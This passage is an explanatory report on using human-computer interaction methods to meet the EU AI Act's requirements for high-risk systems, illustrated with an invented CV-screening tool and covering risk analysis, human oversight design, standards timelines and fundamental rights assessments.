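# Human-computer interaction methods for meeting EU requirements on high-risk AI

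## What EU law requires and where human-computer interaction comes in

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and the design of those systems around what people can notice, understand and do. It draws on computer science, psychology and design. Its practitioners watch people at work, build trial versions of a system and test them with its intended users.

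The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a few AI practices, leaves most AI alone, and places its strictest design duties on "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and medicine. The maker of such a system must govern its data, test it, manage its risks, enable people to oversee it, and document all of this.

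Engineers can meet some of these requirements without involving users, for example by measuring a model's error rate or protecting it against attack. But finding out whether recruiters notice a bad recommendation, or whether they understand a warning in the manual as its writer intended, requires studying recruiters.

### High-risk systems and the people around them

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how people use it. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I (such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys), or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this rule. A component that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health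 or safety, and AI in machinery now falls mainly under machinery law.

Article 6(2) covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as its example for employment.

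A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that judgement and register the system. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits, such as likely performance at work. A tool that scores applicants is therefore high-risk even if a human makes every decision. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), they also address the role of human oversight in classification.

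Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing.

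In an invented example, a software company sells a CV-screening system to a large employer. The system reads 2,000 applications a month and recommends "invite" or "reject" for each, and the employer's recruiters decide. Each month, 100 of the recommendations (5%) are wrong, meaning that a careful reading of the application against the job's criteria would reverse them, and the other 1,900 are correct. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiters are the overseers, who watch the system in use and intervene when needed, and the applicants are the affected persons.

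The recruiters handle 100 applications a day for 20 working days, and on average five a day carry a wrong recommendation. Nothing on the screen shows which ones are wrong. If the recruiters accept every recommendation, all 100 wrong ones from the 20 days become decisions. A wrong "invite" may well be noticed at the interview, but a wrong "reject" probably never will be, because nobody meets the applicant.

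### What the provider must do under Articles 9 to 15

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them both for the intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended uses that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. It must then reduce these risks until what remains is acceptable, taking into account the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

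Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must examine the data for bias and take account of the setting in which the deployer will use the system.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it current. This documentation shows authorities that the system complies. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that someone can later trace what happened.

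Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions for use that cover their purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight arrangements.

Article 14 sets out the duty closest to HCI. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated output), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 15 requires a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that suits the system's purpose, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions.

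The Digital Omnibus left the wording of Article 9 and Articles 12 to 15 unchanged but rewrote parts of Articles 10 and 11. It moved the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias checks to a new Article 4a. "Small mid-caps", the next size up from small and medium-sized companies, can now also use the simplified documentation that the 2024 text allowed those companies. The Omnibus also softened the general duty of AI literacy in Article 4, so providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A provider therefore has little reason to assume that every recruiter who opens the screener understands how it works, although Article 26 still requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

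### Conformity assessment, standards and dates

A high-risk system must be checked against these requirements before it goes on the market. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus indicate that, within Annex III, outside "notified bodies" currently help assess only biometric systems. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

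So no outsider has to examine the CV screener before recruiters start using it. If a market surveillance authority later asks how the provider knew that recruiters could oversee the system, the provider will have to rely on the studies it ran and kept records of.

The articles require "appropriate" accuracy and systems that people can "effectively" oversee, but they give providers few criteria for measuring either. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into technical specifications. The European Commission requests a standard, which experts draft in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. National members comment on the draft during the enquiry stage and normally hold a formal vote afterwards. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

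Citation gives a standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard, or the relevant part of it, covers. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must itself show that it meets all the requirements. Certification to an international standard is no substitute for following a cited one. The European Commission considers the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for AI management systems, out of line with the Act's quality management duty.

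The standards are late. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC met that date only for quality management. To save time, they had decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote whenever an enquiry ends positively. Under that decision, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary, comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version of the standard. If an HCI specialist finds a weakness in the oversight draft at that stage, it may therefore remain in the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's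 ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness in the drafting process.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, and missing standards were one of their main reasons. Under the amended Article 113, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include the CV screener, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products of Annex I. If the provider lawfully puts the screener on the market before 2 December 2027, it must meet the duties only if it later changes the design significantly. Further copies of the unchanged system are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

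As of early December 2026, one of the standards on these subjects, EN 18286 on quality management, carries the presumption of conformity. It serves Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October.

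Among the unfinished standards, the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has visibly reached the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dated May 2026, is the enquiry text. DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November, according to the notice for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited in the second half of 2027, uncomfortably close to the December deadline.

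An older list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, includes two drafts on data, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets and prEN 18283 on bias, and a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. A newer Portail Qualité list has a separate draft for each of those three subjects, all under development: prEN 18229-1 for logging, prEN 18229-2 for transparency and prEN 18229-3 for human oversight. A provider designing an oversight screen today has the text of Article 14 and the draft of prEN 18229-3, which may still change.

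### The basic methods of human-computer interaction

HCI projects usually start with observing people at work. A researcher sits with recruiters while they handle real applications and notes what they look at, how long they take, what interrupts them and where they depart from the official procedure. The result is a description of the context of use: the users, their tasks, equipment and surroundings. Observation reveals habits that people would not think to mention in an interview. But it is slow and covers few people, some of whom work more carefully because someone is watching. Before a new system exists, the researcher can observe only how people work now.

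Task analysis uses those observations to break the work into goals, steps and decisions. An analyst who relies on the manual instead risks describing a procedure that nobody follows. For the CV screener, the steps might be to open the application, read the recommendation, compare it with the job's criteria, decide, and record a reason. At each step, the analyst asks what information the recruiter needs and what could go wrong. The result is a list of possible use errors, which are acts or omissions that lead to a different result than the maker intended or the user expected. A likely use error is that the recruiter reads the recommendation first and then skims the CV for reasons to agree with it.

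In co-design, people who will use a system or be affected by it help to design it, typically in workshops with sketches and scenarios. For a hiring system, recruiters know which gaps in a CV are harmless, and applicants know what the application form leaves out. The workshops produce requirements and design ideas. They sometimes also bring out disagreement about what makes a good candidate, which is useful for the provider to know before it trains a model on past decisions. However, what people ask for in a workshop is a poor predictor of what they will do when they have 100 applications waiting.

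Prototyping means building a rough version to learn from, on paper or as clickable screens. The model does not need to exist yet, because a team member can write the recommendations by hand. This lets a provider find out whether recruiters understand an override control while changing it still takes only an afternoon.

User testing takes two forms, each suited to different questions. In formative evaluation, which happens during design, a few recruiters work through realistic tasks, often thinking aloud. The team looks for problems, fixes them and tests again. This produces a list of problems and their causes. A test with six people can show that a label is misleading, but it can't reliably measure how often the label misleads people.

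Summative evaluation is meant to show that people can use the finished system safely. The testers recruit participants who resemble the real users and set the tasks and the pass mark beforehand. For an oversight task, they also have to plant errors, because a session of 40 applications would contain only two wrong recommendations on average at the screener's normal error rate of 5%. That is far too few to tell whether a recruiter caught them through attention or luck.

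| Duty | HCI methods that serve it | What they supply for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Observation, task analysis, formative evaluation | Ways in which recruiters could misread or misuse a recommendation, with causes |
| Article 10, data governance | Observation, co-design | How past hiring decisions came about, and which applicants the data must cover |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Reports from all the methods, above all summative evaluation | Evidence for the file |
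| Article 12, logging | Task analysis | The events worth recording, such as whether a recruiter opened the CV before deciding |
| Article 13, transparency and instructions | Formative and summative evaluation | Whether recruiters can find the stated limits and apply them |
| Article 14, human oversight | Task analysis, prototyping, formative and summative evaluation | Workable controls, and the share of planted errors that recruiters catch |
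| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Co-design, summative evaluation | Which errors matter most, and how accurate recruiter and system are together |

The fit is loosest for Article 15, where robustness and cybersecurity are mostly engineering, and closest for Article 14.

### Explanation, action and the measurement of understanding

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, much of the HCI research on AI dealt with ethics, bias and how to explain a model's output to people. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) argued that the proposal called for more. Ethics guidelines treat trustworthiness as a set of values that designers may weigh differently, whereas the proposal made it a legal matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because people responsible for controlling a risk must be able to act on it, the paper called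 on HCI to provide "human-machine interface tools for better oversight and action" and to take part in data governance, testing and documentation. On this view, an explanation is useful when it helps the overseer to act.

The Act links understanding a system's output to being able to act on it. Article 13 requires that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the abilities that Article 14 requires for human oversight include overriding the output and stopping the system. A CV-screening tool that highlights the phrases behind a "reject" but offers only a "confirm" button would fail Article 14, however good its highlights were. A recruiter with an override button also needs to see the CV, because otherwise they have no grounds for using the button.

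The final 2024 text renamed the proposal's "user" the "deployer", a clearer term for an organisation whose employees use the system. Overseers no longer have to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations; they must be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones, a goal that a provider can design and test for. The legislators also required deployers to choose competent overseers and give them authority, so effective oversight no longer depends only on a good interface. They added Article 86, which counts against the 2022 reading. It gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects them. A rejected applicant cannot override the decision but is owed the explanation itself, even if it may later support a complaint.

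Whether an interface supports action still depends on the person using it. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) made this point central to *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* while the Act was in its last legislative stages. They argued that oversight and transparency depend on how people perceive and interpret a system, yet the Act leaves both terms underdefined. For example, providers must give information about accuracy and limitations, but the Act does not specify how detailed it must be or how to produce it. The term "transparency" is also misleading because it sounds like a physical property that an engineer could measure by examining the system alone.

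Calero Valdez and colleagues would measure users' information processing awareness, meaning how far users perceive, understand and can predict the way the system handles information. They contrast this with a common questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks people to rate the explanations. A recruiter may rate them highly and still not know when the screener goes wrong. More information does not always help, because a large amount of it can persuade people to accept a result they have not checked. Users can also distrust a system that deserves their trust. Calero Valdez and colleagues expect rushed and inconsistent implementation if there are no sound methods of assessment, as they believe happened with the EU's data protection law.

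Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people "can effectively oversee", and inspecting the screen does not establish that anyone can. The Act divides the work between provider and deployer, so a provider could argue with some justification that what a tired recruiter does with the system is the deployer's responsibility. But the provider's own duty still depends on whether people are able to oversee the system. The paper is a position paper that reports no experiment and proposes no pass mark. Its claim is much stronger for Articles 13 and 14 than for logging, where an engineer can check most of the requirement directly.

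Suppose two providers sell candidate-screening systems with the same override button. Recruiters catch 70 of 100 wrong recommendations with one system and 10 of 100 with the other. A reviewer who checked only their features would pass both. The Act sets no numerical threshold for effective oversight, so the provider has to choose one and be ready to justify it to an authority. Article 9 requires providers to set their thresholds before testing.

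## Studying the work and finding the risks of use

A provider needs to know which mistakes recruiters are likely to make, and whom those mistakes would harm, before it can set a sensible pass mark for oversight. Article 9 requires providers to look for these risks but does not specify how. One HCI method starts with studying recruiters at work and ends with a table of possible errors, harms and countermeasures. Medical device makers have long used the same approach to study how people use their products.

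### The steps and limits of Article 9

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 9* divides the risk management process into steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adds any risks found in data collected after release. Although misuse first appears in the text at the estimation step, the provider has to look for misuse risks during identification too, because it cannot estimate a risk it has not identified.

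"Misuse" is broader here than in everyday speech. It can be intentional or unintentional, according to a note to the definition in prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management. If the provider intends recruiters to read every application, a recruiter who sorts the list by recommendation and never opens the bottom half is misusing the screener, however good their reasons. A manager who buys a screener designed for office jobs and uses it to fill warehouse posts is also misusing it.

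The provider's duty covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If an employer allows only one minute to check each application, the provider can't remove the resulting risk through design, but it can state how long a proper check takes, so the risk stays in its analysis. Under *Recital 65*, the instructions for use should cover foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. The recital encourages providers to give the system extra training to deal with such misuse where appropriate, but doesn't require it.

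For designers, the most important part of Article 9 is the order of measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. The earlier measures depend less on people's memory and attention. For example, leaving out a bulk-reject button protects applicants even when the recruiter is tired, whereas a warning in the manual helps only if the recruiter has read it and remembers it at the right moment.

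The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels.

The provider must consider the deployer's expected knowledge and training, the "presumable context" of use, and any likely harm to minors or other vulnerable groups. The word "presumable" leaves room for guesswork, but a provider that has guessed will have little evidence to show an authority. Spending a few days studying the work at a customer's office also costs far less than redesigning a finished product.

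### Watching recruiters work

While watching a recruiter work, the researcher asks about what has just happened, for example why the recruiter skipped a page. Asking about concrete events works better than asking about the job in general, because people tend to answer general questions by describing the official procedure. The researcher should observe experienced and new recruiters on both busy and quiet days, as well as anyone who uses a screen reader or works in a second language. Short interviews with the hiring manager and the IT department reveal pressures that recruiters take for granted.

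Suppose the provider's researcher spends four days with the employer's four recruiters. They split each day's 100 applications evenly. Because interviews fill most of the day, each recruiter has about 75 minutes to screen 25 applications, or three minutes per application. When the researcher asks them to judge a few applications as carefully as they would like, they need about eight minutes for each. At that pace, a recruiter can read at most nine applications in 75 minutes, so the four can carefully read at most 36 of the 100. If they pick those 36 at random, they will carefully read 1.8 of the day's five wrong recommendations on average. A clearer explanation on the screen would help with those, but the recruiters would hardly look at the other 3.2.

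Workplace conditions can also change how well the AI itself performs. Urquhart and colleagues cite fieldwork in which workflow, infrastructure and culture affected a system's ability to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Because the researchers studied a system already in use, their work is good evidence that such conditions matter, but weaker evidence that a visit before release would have revealed them.

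The researcher uses the visit to write a description of the users and the context of use, which for the screener might fill two pages. It would record that the recruiters have between one and 15 years' experience and no training in statistics, that they screen in blocks of 20 to 30 minutes between interviews, and that their laptop screens have little room for both the CV and the recommendation. The researcher should mark each statement as observed, reported or assumed, so that an authority can see what the provider knows and the team can see what to check at the next customer. The visit covers only four recruiters at one of the product's 40 customers, so further visits should go to the customers that differ most from the first.

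### From steps to a table of risks

In the task analysis that follows, the analyst divides a step further only where a mistake could matter. "Open the application" can stay as one step, but "Compare the CV with the criteria" is worth dividing because a recruiter has to find the criterion, find the evidence and judge whether the evidence is enough, and can make a mistake at each point.

At every step, the analyst asks what a recruiter could misread, skip or use for another purpose. Human-factors methods make these questions more systematic. In SHERPA, for example, which dates from the 1980s, the analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection, then works through the typical errors for that class. For a check, these include leaving it out and checking the wrong thing. Two analysts who work separately and then compare their lists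 will usually find more possible errors than one analyst working alone.

The cause of an error matters as much as the error itself, because it determines the fix. If the recruiter did not see a warning, the designer has to move it or make it larger. If the recruiter saw it but misunderstood it, the designer has to reword it. If the recruiter understood it but ignored it because of a backlog, the problem needs a different kind of fix.

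Next the analyst rates the harm. In the CEN-CENELEC draft, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The analyst can judge severity fairly well without a test by asking what the applicant loses, whether anyone will notice the error and whether anyone can correct it. A wrong "reject" should therefore get a higher rating than a wrong "invite", which wastes only an hour of interviewing, even though the screen presents both the same way. Probability is much harder to judge before a test, because nobody knows how often recruiters will make a given error. The analyst has to use a rough label based on observation until the provider can measure the rate.

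Here are three rows for the screener, which the provider fills in while it still has only a prototype.

| Step and possible error | Cause | Harm | Rating | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the recommendation: the recruiter sees "reject" first and then looks in the CV for reasons to agree | The recommendation stands above the CV, and there are three minutes per application | A suitable applicant gets no interview, and nobody notices | Serious, frequent | Design: show the CV and criteria first, and the recommendation once the recruiter has entered a provisional view |
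| Interpreting the recommendation: the recruiter takes "reject" as a judgement on an applicant whose scanned CV the system could not read | The system treats missing text as missing qualifications | The same, mostly for applicants who have only paper documents | Serious, occasional | Design: give no recommendation when text extraction fails, and mark the application "not read" |
| Deciding: the recruiter confirms a block of 30 "reject" recommendations without opening them | There is a backlog on Fridays, and the list has a "select all" box | At a 5% error rate, each block contains 1.5 wrong rejections on average | Serious, occasional | Design: remove multiple selection. Control: alert the team leader to very fast decisions. Information: state the time that a proper check takes |

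The provider can eliminate the misreading of scanned CVs at little cost. It does so before release, so the finished system's 100 wrong recommendations a month do not include these cases.

If recruiters take 30 seconds to enter a provisional view before seeing each recommendation, 25 applications use 12.5 of their 75 minutes. This leaves less time to review each application and makes the Friday shortcut more tempting. Article 9 requires providers to consider how their measures interact, including effects like this one. The provider also has to find out whether entering a provisional view improves decisions, since recruiters in a hurry could type anything to get past this step.

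Removing the "select all" box will not completely stop block rejection, because a determined recruiter can export the list to a spreadsheet and send the rejections from there. The provider must record this as a residual risk and judge whether it is acceptable.

Some teams rate severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A rare error that ends someone's career (5 × 1) and a frequent typing mistake (1 × 5) then look equally urgent. Describing severity and probability in words is safer. A more serious weakness is that the table contains only the errors that somebody thought of.

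### What medical device makers already do

Device makers call this kind of table a use-related risk analysis. It is part of the complete usability engineering process in the international standard IEC 62366-1 (published in 2015, amended in 2020). The manufacturer first writes a use specification covering the medical purpose, patients, users, surroundings and how the device works, and then identifies the interface features that affect safety, the use errors they could cause, and the hazards that could result.

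The manufacturer uses these to write hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of steps that could lead to harm. For example, a nurse programming an infusion pump might overlook a decimal point and give ten times the dose. The manufacturer then specifies the interface, improves it through rounds of formative evaluation, and finally tests selected scenarios in a summative evaluation. It may select them by the severity of the possible harm. If it could drop a scenario because it judged a fatal error "very unlikely", it would never find out whether that judgment was correct.

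EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error, and it describes users' knowledge, experience, education and training in terms very similar to those in Article 9 of the AI Act. For devices that fall under both laws, the current guidance is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a joint text from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it recommends user-centred design and treats documentation of usability engineering as a requirement of both laws. It also counts human oversight as a risk management measure, to which manufacturers should apply the usual order of priority, starting with safe design. The guidance goes further than the text of the AI Act, since the term "usability engineering" does not appear in Articles 9 to 15. It does not apply to companies that sell CV screeners, although they could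 reasonably use it as a model.

Article 9(10) allows a provider that must already manage risks under another EU law to combine the two processes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (August 2026), a guide for device makers, likewise concludes that manufacturers can build AI Act controls into their existing systems if they fully cover both sets of requirements. A manufacturer can therefore keep one table of use errors and add rows for the AI. Labeling those rows would be wise because the legal arrangement is still changing.

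The medical device industry wanted to meet the AI requirements solely through device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe reports that the political agreement of 7 May 2026 rejected this approach, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question settled. But the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, also provides for limiting individual duties under Articles 9 to 15 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and issue guidelines on combining the processes by 1 August 2027. Meanwhile, the EU is reforming device law. According to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a German press release from September, the association of technical inspection bodies TÜV-Verband warned that this reform could still take devices out of the AI Act.

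Most of the device process applies to the CV screener with little change: the use specification, the scenarios, the search for causes in the interface instead of in the user's character, and the priority given to severe harms. Its treatment of deliberate misuse is harder to apply. IEC 62366-1 covers normal use, which includes honest mistakes. A manufacturer can use the process to identify "abnormal use", meaning deliberate violations that no reasonable interface could prevent, but not to assess or reduce the risks of that use. The AI Act has no such category, so if a provider can foresee that recruiters will export the list to get round a control, it has to evaluate that risk.

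Use errors are also harder to define for an AI system. A nurse who enters a dose into an infusion pump that differs from the prescription has made a use error. When a recruiter accepts a recommendation, which the interface allows, whether that is an error depends on the individual job application, and the recruiter cannot look up the answer. Scenarios for an AI system therefore have to include wrong outputs as a normal condition of use, which has no direct equivalent in the pump's scenarios. A new version of the model can also change which applications the system gets wrong while the screen stays the same, so an analysis based only on the screen goes out of date without anyone noticing.

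### Risk sources hidden in the Act

The device standard covers little that is particular to AI, and Article 9 does not fill the gap because it names no specific source of risk. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) looked for such sources in the rest of Articles 9 to 15. They split the high-risk requirements, including the introductory Article 8, into 111 single statements and removed those that impose no duty on providers or deployers, which left 87 requirements.

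Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified each requirement as dealing with an AI-specific risk, a process or a document. They weighted their votes by confidence, at 0.33 for low, 0.66 for medium and 1 for high. Of the 87 requirements, 27 (31%) dealt with AI-specific risks, 40 with processes and 20 with documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 dealt with processes. Schnitzer and colleagues infer that the legislators deliberately left it to providers to identify the risks.

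The raters had also written a short label for each risk they saw. Two researchers merged the 107 labels into 40 risk sources in three clusters: data (17 sources), human-AI interaction (13), and technical weaknesses and cybersecurity (10). The interaction cluster includes automation bias, output that people cannot interpret, overseers with too little skill or understanding, and missing functions for intervening in or stopping the system.

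For the CV screener, the list is best used to check the table after it has been drafted. An analyst who reaches "insufficient understanding of the AI system" and finds no matching row knows where to look again. The entries are too general to be rows themselves. A designer can't learn from the entry "automation bias" that recruiters see the word "reject" before the CV, or that the problem is worst on Fridays. A provider that just copied the 40 entries into its file and ticked them off would therefore learn nothing about its own users.

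The list is also a minimum, as Schnitzer and colleagues stress. It omits some familiar problems, such as a change over time in the kind of data the system receives. The raters agreed least on the category on which the list depends. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.61 for that category, just at the study's threshold for "substantial". The analysis also uses the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendment, so three of the 40 entries, on the leakage and misuse of sensitive information, rest on a paragraph of Article 10 that has since moved to Article 4a.

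A workshop can widen the search further. The researcher gives recruiters, engineers and a customer support worker the description of the context and the list of steps. Each person writes down possible errors alone before the group discusses any, so that the first speaker doesn't steer the others. A language model can use the same two documents to propose dozens of rows in a minute. It may well suggest errors that nobody in the room considered, but it can't account for the Friday backlog unless the description mentions it. Proposals from either source are guesses until observation, incident reports or a test supports them. Counting all the rows would therefore overrate the exercise. A better measure is the number of new rows that are confirmed and lead to a change in the design.

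### The fundamental rights objection

The CEN-CENELEC draft is explicitly based on "product-safety-focused risk management". Critics object that this suits injuries much better than violations of rights. A manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe an injury is, reduces the risk, and accepts the small risk that remains because the product is useful. But an applicant who loses an interview through discrimination is wronged even if the screening system treats applicants better on average than recruiters did, and the benefit to others does not compensate that person. The company that decides how much risk is acceptable also earns money from the product.

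Suppose 200 of the CV screener's 2,000 monthly applicants have taken a career break to care for a child, and most of them are women. If the screener's 100 wrong recommendations are spread evenly across applicants, ten concern this group, an error rate of 5%. If 50 concern this group, its error rate is 25%, against 2.8% for the other 1,800 applicants. An analyst who rates "wrong recommendation" as a single hazard will give both cases the same rating, because the total is 100 in each, even though the uneven case raises a serious question of sex discrimination.

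Analysing the hazard separately for each group would show the difference, so part of the objection applies only to crude analysis. The rest is harder to answer, because whether unequal treatment is lawful depends on whether the law recognises a justification for it, and an estimate of probability cannot settle that. The CEN-CENELEC draft has an annex on fundamental rights that covers differences in how those rights are protected and criteria for accepting interferences with them, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

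*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, makes a legal version of the objection. It argues that the provider's duties mainly serve the internal market and the free movement of AI products. Because the EU has fully harmonised these duties, member states cannot add stricter ones. On this reading, stronger protection of rights has to come from deployers.

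Despite this objection, the table can help find risks to fundamental rights. Watching recruiters at work revealed that the system rejects people whose scanned documents it cannot read, which a lawyer working only from the Charter of Fundamental Rights would have been unlikely to find. But the table should not be used to decide which risks to tolerate. When a row points to unequal treatment, the provider should have a lawyer establish whether it is lawful before anyone rates its frequency, because unlawful treatment is still unlawful if it is only "occasional".

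### Article 27 and the people affected

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do this for most of the uses in Annex III, as must any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city council that buys the CV screener must therefore do the assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses it in the same way need not, even though a wrongly rejected applicant loses as much in either case.

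RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording, which lists six things the assessment must contain. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates them when circumstances change.

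Much of this overlaps with the provider's study of the workplace. Article 27 lets deployers rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases, so the council could start from the provider's context description and table, but it would have to replace the details with its own. For example, if each of its recruiters handles 60 applications a day instead of 25, the problem with careful reading becomes much worse.

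The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must develop a template questionnaire for the assessment. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to refer in it to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traced the origins of the duty and had already proposed elements for such a template. A questionnaire makes assessments easier to compare, but also easier to complete without studying the work. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine whether the Act's assessment model protects people adequately, especially those who are vulnerable or belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. An assessment of the screener that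 looks at women and disabled people separately could miss a problem that mainly affects disabled women.

None of the six items involves talking with the people concerned. Recital 96 says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, and Recital 65 says that providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", but neither recital creates an enforceable duty.

The argument for involving applicants is that they know things recruiters and engineers do not. An applicant who uses a screen reader knows that the upload form drops half of the CV, and one who has changed their name knows that their certificates no longer match it. The recruiter sees only an incomplete application. Schnitzer and colleagues give some indirect support for involving a wider range of people. They used four raters from one institution with similar training, and they warn that agreement within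 such a group shows consistency, not correctness. Their warning does not establish that applicants would find more risks than, say, an employment lawyer.

A provider can ask a group of experts and a group of applicants to list the risks of its system separately, and then compare the lists. Suppose the experts name 30 risks, the applicants name 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The applicants have then added eight that the experts missed, for a total of 38. A formula that biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives an estimate of 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 risks, which would leave 12 undiscovered.

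The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. But both groups will name the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Risks that only one group can see reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The estimate can suggest whether another workshop is worthwhile, but it is too rough to prove that the search is complete. The provider also has to check the eight risks that only applicants named, because some may not exist.

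Finding the right applicants is difficult because rejected applicants have little reason to help the employer, and those who volunteer may be unusually confident or angry. The provider should pay participants and recruit them through outside organisations, such as job centres and disability associations. Even then, applicants can describe only what they experience. Someone who receives a standard rejection letter cannot tell whether the screener misread the CV, the recruiter skipped it or another candidate was better.

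## Data governance: labelling, representativeness and bias checks

Some of the screener's errors start in the data the provider used to build it. If the provider trains the model on 50,000 old applications, each labelled with a recruiter's decision, the model learns to imitate those decisions, including the hurried ones. Article 10 therefore covers how people chose, labelled and checked the data as well as what the files contain.

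### What Article 10 requires of the data

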